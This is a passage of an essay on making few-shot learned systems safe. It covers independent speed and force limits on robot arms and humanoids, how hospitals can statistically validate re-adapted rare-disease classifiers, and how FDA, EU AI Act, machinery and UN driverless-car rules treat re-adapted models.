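Engineers have long protected people from industrial robots without relying on the robots to choose good movements. A separate controller can cap the arm's speed, limit how hard it pushes, and cut the power if the arm leaves its permitted space or a person comes too close. These limits work the same way however many demonstrations the robot's policy learned from.

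Speed limits help because the energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kg carries 5 joules at one metre per second but only 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. Slower arms also stop sooner, so people can safely come closer. If a person walks towards the robot at speed $v_h$ while the arm moves towards them at $v_r$, the system must react at a distance of at least

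$$d = v_h(t_r+t_s) + v_r t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}v_r t_s,$$

where $t_r$ is the reaction time and $t_s$ the time the arm takes to brake. For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.4 seconds, the distance is 1.1 metres. With the arm at a quarter of that speed and the same brakes, it falls to about 0.36 metres.

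A robot's speed limit is the strongest support for the safeguards view in any of the three fields. An engineer can test the limit once, and the result still applies when the robot learns a new task, whereas a hospital has to recalibrate its lists of diagnoses for every new task. The limit also holds when somebody deliberately misleads the robot. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of a set of dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones, compared with 82% for an earlier robot model, but a speed limit applies even to the requests a model fails to resist.

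Limits of this kind can make a few-shot policy acceptable on a slow, light arm that handles soft or blunt objects, even if the policy fails half the time. Its success rate then affects whether the robot is worth buying, but not whether it is safe. Cowling's task with a green ball and Zheng and colleagues' task with a yellow cube fit this description.

The argument works only if the limits are independent of the learned model. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models designed to stop work when they detect a person in the robot's operating area, but warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". This feature may prevent some accidents, but it can fail in the same unfamiliar scenes as the policy. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes combining AI safeguards with traditional physical ones, which is the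 right approach as long as the physical safeguards can prevent serious injury on their own.

Limits on a robot's speed, force and workspace can fail to prevent injury because of what the robot is holding. A push of 50 newtons through a fingertip pad of one square centimetre is uncomfortable, but the same push through a square millimetre of knife edge produces a hundred times the pressure. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give the example of handing hot coffee to a child in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, which a robot could do slowly, gently and within its permitted space. An engineer therefore has to reconsider the limits whenever the robot gets a new tool or object, and few-shot learning makes this happen much more often.

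Some harm happens after the robot has finished. If it puts the wrong bracket in a container and a worker fits it to a car, the fault might injure a driver months later. Preventing this requires inspecting the parts, since slowing the arm wouldn't help. In other tasks, the safety limits cause problems. A robot that can't push hard enough to hurt a patient probably can't lift one either, and a robot that cuts its power halfway through a lift could drop the patient.

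Humanoids add a further problem, because stopping may not be safe. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a robot that walks, crouches and balances while handling objects. A robot on two legs has to keep adjusting its balance, so cutting its power can make it fall. A 70-kilogram humanoid falling from a standing position releases roughly 600 joules, over a hundred times the energy of the arm in the earlier example. Its backup controller needs to lower it safely to the ground, whatever floor it is crossing and whatever it is carrying.

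## What would have to be shown before relying on one

Unlike a test of a robot's speed limit, a test of a few-shot learner is valid only until someone changes the support set, the examples the model is built from. If a hospital replaces two of its eight example images of a disease, the classifier's average for that disease changes, and last month's test results apply to a classifier that the hospital no longer uses. The model might also differ from one hospital to the next.

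André and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about one trained model from uncertainty about the learning procedure, which includes variation from different training examples, random seeds and settings. The confidence intervals they study, which they say the FDA requires from companies, describe only the trained model. Such an interval would no longer apply once a hospital re-adapted the model. A regulator could approve the adaptation procedure once or require a test of every adapted model.

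### Approving the procedure or testing every model

The case for approving the procedure goes as follows.

1. A developer can fix the whole procedure in advance, including the pre-trained model, the rules for choosing examples, the settings and the automatic checks.
2. Tests of many models made with this procedure show how good they usually are and how bad the worst ones are.
3. If nearly all of them are good enough, the next one probably will be too.
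4. A hospital that follows the procedure may therefore rely on its own version without testing it.

The main objection is that the next hospital or disease may not resemble the ones in the tests. It also takes many cases to find out how bad the worst versions are. By the zero-failure formula, a developer would have to test 59 versions and find no bad ones to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of versions are good enough. If each version needed 29 test cases of its own, the developer would need 1,711 cases, or about 3.4 million scans for a disease that appears in one scan in 2,000. So the developer would have to test the procedure on common diseases and assume that it works as well on rare ones, which probably appeared less often in pre-training. Even if that assumption held, one hospital in twenty could have a bad version without knowing it.

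The case for testing every model starts from the patient.

1. Patients depend on the one model that their hospital uses.
2. Models made with the same procedure can differ a lot when they learn from few examples, as the repeated draws by Kang and colleagues showed.
3. Only a test of the hospital's own version can show whether it is one of the bad ones.
4. Every version therefore needs its own test, and each re-adaptation starts the count again.

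The main objection to this rule is that the hospital has to hold back the labels that would improve its model most. A hospital that adapted a model on eight cases and then found 29 more could test the old model on the 29 or adapt a new one on all 37. The new one would probably be better, but nobody would know how good it was. The rule also gives hospitals a reason to keep an outdated model because it has already passed the test.

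The two kinds of evidence are much stronger together. Suppose tests of the procedure have shown that 95% of versions find 98% of cases, while the other 5% find only 60%. A hospital tries its own version on five cases of the disease, and the version finds all five. A good version would do this 90% of the time and a bad one 8% of the time, so the chance that the hospital has a bad version falls from 5% to about 0.5%. Without the earlier tests, the five cases would be consistent with a model that misses 45% of patients with the disease.

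A small local test is less useful for catching mediocre versions. If the mediocre versions find 85% of cases, they pass the test 44% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of having one only to 2.5%.

### A hospital with eight images per class

Suppose a hospital adapts a classifier for a rare disease on eight images with the disease and eight without. It wants to show with 95% confidence that the classifier finds at least 90% of patients who have the disease, a share known as its sensitivity. If the classifier finds every case in the test, 29 positive cases are enough. If it misses one, the hospital needs the smallest $n$ for which a classifier with exactly 90% sensitivity would rarely do so well:

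$$0.9^n + n \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{\,n-1} \le 0.05.$$

The answer is 46 cases. The table also gives the average number of scans needed to find that many cases, at a rate of one case per 2,000 scans, and the chance that a good classifier passes.

| Misses allowed | Positive cases | Scans | Chance of passing at 95% sensitivity | Chance of passing at 98% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 58,000 | 23% | 56% |
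| 1 | 46 | 92,000 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 122,000 | 41% | 88% |

A hospital that takes 20,000 suitable scans a year would see ten cases a year, so the shortest test would last almost three years. A classifier that really finds 95% of patients would fail it three times out of four. The hospital also has to choose the test beforehand. If it plans a test of 29 cases but extends it to 46 after one miss, a classifier with only 90% sensitivity passes about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

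Searching the archive for past diagnoses is much faster than waiting for new patients. But the archive includes only the cases that doctors diagnosed. If doctors missed a third of all cases and the classifier misses the same ones, it could score 100% on the archive while finding only two thirds of patients. Older scans may also come from a scanner that the hospital has since replaced.

False alarms are easier to measure, because nearly every scan is negative and this hospital takes almost 400 a week. They matter a lot when the disease is rare. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans, 58,000 scans produce about 2,900 false alarms and at most 29 correct ones, so at most about one flag in a hundred is right.

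### Ways round the shortage

Ten hospitals of this size would together see 29 cases in about three and a half months. They needn't share images, since each can run the classifier on its own patients and report only the counts. If each hospital has adapted its own version, they can exchange versions and run each one on all 29 cases.

However, pooled results can hide poor performance at one hospital. A model that finds 97% of cases at nine hospitals and half at a tenth, which has an unusual scanner, averages 92%. The tenth hospital would contribute about three of the 29 test cases, and the model would get all three right one time in eight. The hospitals also mustn't keep re-adapting a failed model until a version passes. A procedure that produces only models with 90% sensitivity has a 38% chance of passing the 29-case test at least once in ten independent attempts.

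In silent running, the software processes every new scan without showing clinicians its answers, and researchers later compare those answers with the final diagnoses. This tests the classifier on the hospital's own patients, with the disease at its natural frequency. Within weeks it would measure the false-alarm rate and reveal practical faults, such as a scanner that stores its images upside down, but it doesn't produce positive cases any faster.

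Someone has to look again at the scans that the software flags but clinicians call healthy, and at a random sample of those that neither flags. Otherwise, the comparison will count some of the clinicians' mistakes as the software's. The software may also notice a tumour that everybody else missed, so a responsible trial would have a separate radiologist check such flags within days.

Silent running also lets the hospital use each new case for both testing and learning. It can record the current version's answer first, then add the case to the support set. After 29 cases, it has tested 29 slightly different versions on one case each. The results are good evidence of how well the procedure works at this hospital, and if more examples only make the model better, they understate the latest version's performance. But one wrong label could make the latest version worse than all the earlier ones,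 so it still needs its own check.

After silent running, the hospital can release the software in stages, with the early stages limiting how many patients a bad version can affect before it is withdrawn. Clinicians might at first see the software's answer only after recording their own, and later see it while they read the scan. The hospital should decide in advance what would make it go back a stage. For instance, it could withdraw any version that misses two or more of its first ten positive cases. Under this rule, it would withdraw a version with 60% sensitivity 95% of the time and one with 98% sensitivity only 2% of the time.

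The hospital could also claim less. Showing a sensitivity of at least 80% takes 14 positive cases without a miss, and 50% takes five. Or the hospital could keep the 90% claim but restrict it to adults on one type of scanner. That still takes 29 cases, and they will be harder to find, but the classifier is more likely to pass if the restriction excludes the patients it handles badly. The restriction has to depend on something the hospital knows before the diagnosis, so it couldn't be limited to tumours over a centimetre, for example.

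The most practical option is to have clinicians read every scan as they do now and use the classifier only to prompt a second look. If it misses a case, the patient is no worse off than without it, as long as clinicians don't read less carefully. Suppose clinicians find 70% of cases alone and the prompts lead them to half of the rest, for a total of 85%. If the software made them careless, their own rate would have to fall below 40% before they found fewer cases in total than they do today, provided the prompts still led them to half of the cases they missed.

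In this example, the hospital would find about four extra patients in 58,000 scans. At two minutes each, the 2,900 false alarms would take about 97 hours to review, which is more than 20 hours for each extra patient found. That may be worthwhile for a curable cancer but not for a harmless condition. The benefit is also uncertain, because the cases clinicians miss are likely to be hard for the classifier too. Five ordinary test cases would show little about how well it detects them.

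### What the rules ask of a re-adapted model

The FDA's rules come close to combining the two approaches. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that manufacturers describe the changes they plan to make to an AI device, how they will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect they expect. The FDA reviews this plan when the manufacturer first applies to sell the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one, but that the guidance sets out which changes still need one.

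A manufacturer could list adaptation to a hospital's own images as a planned change. The plan would have to specify how many images the hospital needs, who labels them and what test each version must pass. The FDA could then approve the procedure once and still require a test of every model. Test cases would still be scarce, and a plan that demanded 29 positive cases from every hospital would be useless for most rare diseases. A plan for one disease would probably not cover adaptation to another, because that would change what the device is for.

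The European Union's main requirements for high-risk AI don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act to postpone them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices within the full scope of the Act, although the European Commission had proposed removing them. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* gives August 2028 as the date for most medical devices with AI.

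The Act will require the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It sets no minimum number of examples. Specialists can check eight images for errors in a few minutes, but eight images can hardly represent all the ways a disease looks. A manufacturer would have to argue that pre-training makes up for the missing variety. That argument is harder to make for the test data, which must meet the same standard, because pre-training doesn't supply any test cases.

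Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the rules. A change that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment doesn't count as substantial, so the original approval could cover re-adaptation planned in this way. A hospital that made a substantial modification would take on the manufacturer's legal duties, which few hospitals could fulfil. Bristows' *European Commission proposes dramatic simplification overhaul* describes a proposal to allow similar plans under the EU's medical device law.

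Systems already on sale when the new rules take effect will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Switching to a different pre-trained model would probably count as a significant change, but replacing a few example images probably wouldn't, even though it can change a one-shot classifier's accuracy by many percentage points. The rule could therefore miss the changes that matter most to patients.

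For robots, the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly self-evolving through machine learning. A policy that keeps learning from its own runs fits that description, but one that someone adapts with ten demonstrations and then freezes arguably doesn't. The rule covers only parts that perform a safety function. If a separate controller protects people by limiting the arm's speed and force, the robot's policy can change without affecting that controller.

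The rules for machinery are still changing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* limits how far the AI Act itself applies to machines. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to machinery law, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's amended definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure would endanger people, even if its purpose isn't to protect them. A few-shot policy might count as one if nothing else stopped the arm from hitting someone. Teaching the robot a new task could then require another assessment, which gives manufacturers a good reason to build in limits that don't depend on the policy.

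The new rules for driverless cars rely more on the manufacturer's reasoning and monitoring than on fixed tests. A United Nations forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it after release. The car must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

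The rules come in two versions because countries regulate cars differently. One version is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and it isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The other version also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says this second version won't automatically change American law.

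According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), neither version relies much on pass-or-fail tests. In the draft that Sidley analysed, the version that also suits the United States had no numerical performance requirements. A manufacturer would have to choose and justify, for example, how many stopped school buses a car must meet without a failure.

A car company that re-adapts its system after approval will also need a sound process for updates. Waymo's trouble with school buses, for example, began with an update. All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* reports that approval covers the manufacturer's strategy for software updates and that manufacturers must report safety-relevant software problems afterwards. A company that adapted its system to five recordings of overturned lorries would presumably have to show that its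 cars still handled everything else.

### A safety case for the hospital

Both versions of the UN rules are built around the safety case. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a valid safety case among the draft's requirements. Sidley describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer starts with a claim about the system in use and divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true. It then gives evidence for each and explains why that evidence is good enough. This structure lets a critic challenge a single step without disputing the whole case.

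The same method works for a classifier. The hospital's main claim might be that using its classifier to prompt review finds patients whom clinicians would have missed and exposes nobody to unreasonable risk. The table sketches an argument for this claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength with few labels |
|---|---|---|
| The software accepts only scans of the kind it was set up for | Attempts to feed it other scans | Strong |
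| The sixteen example images have correct labels and come from different patients | Independent checks by three specialists | Strong |
| The adaptation procedure usually produces good classifiers | Tests at many hospitals, on common diseases | Moderate, since rare diseases may differ |
| This version finds most patients with the disease | Positive cases that played no part in adaptation | **Weakest step** |
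| It wrongly flags no more than 5% of healthy scans | A few weeks of silent running | Strong |
| Clinicians read scans as carefully as before | Their own readings, recorded before they see the flags | Moderate, since they may behave differently when observed |
| The hospital will notice if performance drops | Regular counts of flags, and follow-up of missed cases | Moderate, since missed cases come to light slowly |

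The weakest step in the argument matters much less if the classifier only prompts clinicians to look at a scan than if it works alone. If the prompts never found a patient, clinicians would waste time on false alarms, but patients would be about as safe as before. If the hospital instead let the classifier clear scans that no clinician would read, every patient it missed would go home undiagnosed. The whole argument would then depend on the classifier's sensitivity, which a few positive cases can't establish. The same evidence can therefore be enough to use the classifier as a prompt but not to replace a reader with it.

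A safety case can look more convincing than it is. If the main claim depends on all seven smaller claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is only about 70%. The people who write the case also usually want it approved, so they should state before the trial which results would make them give up the claim, and someone with no interest in the outcome should review it.

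A table of this kind also shows which evidence the hospital must renew when it changes its example images. The tests of the procedure and of the software's limits still apply. Specialists have to check the new images, which takes minutes. The hospital can measure the new version's false alarms overnight on scans stored during silent running. It can reuse only the positive test cases that it hasn't added to the support set, and with so few cases of the disease, it will want to add them all.
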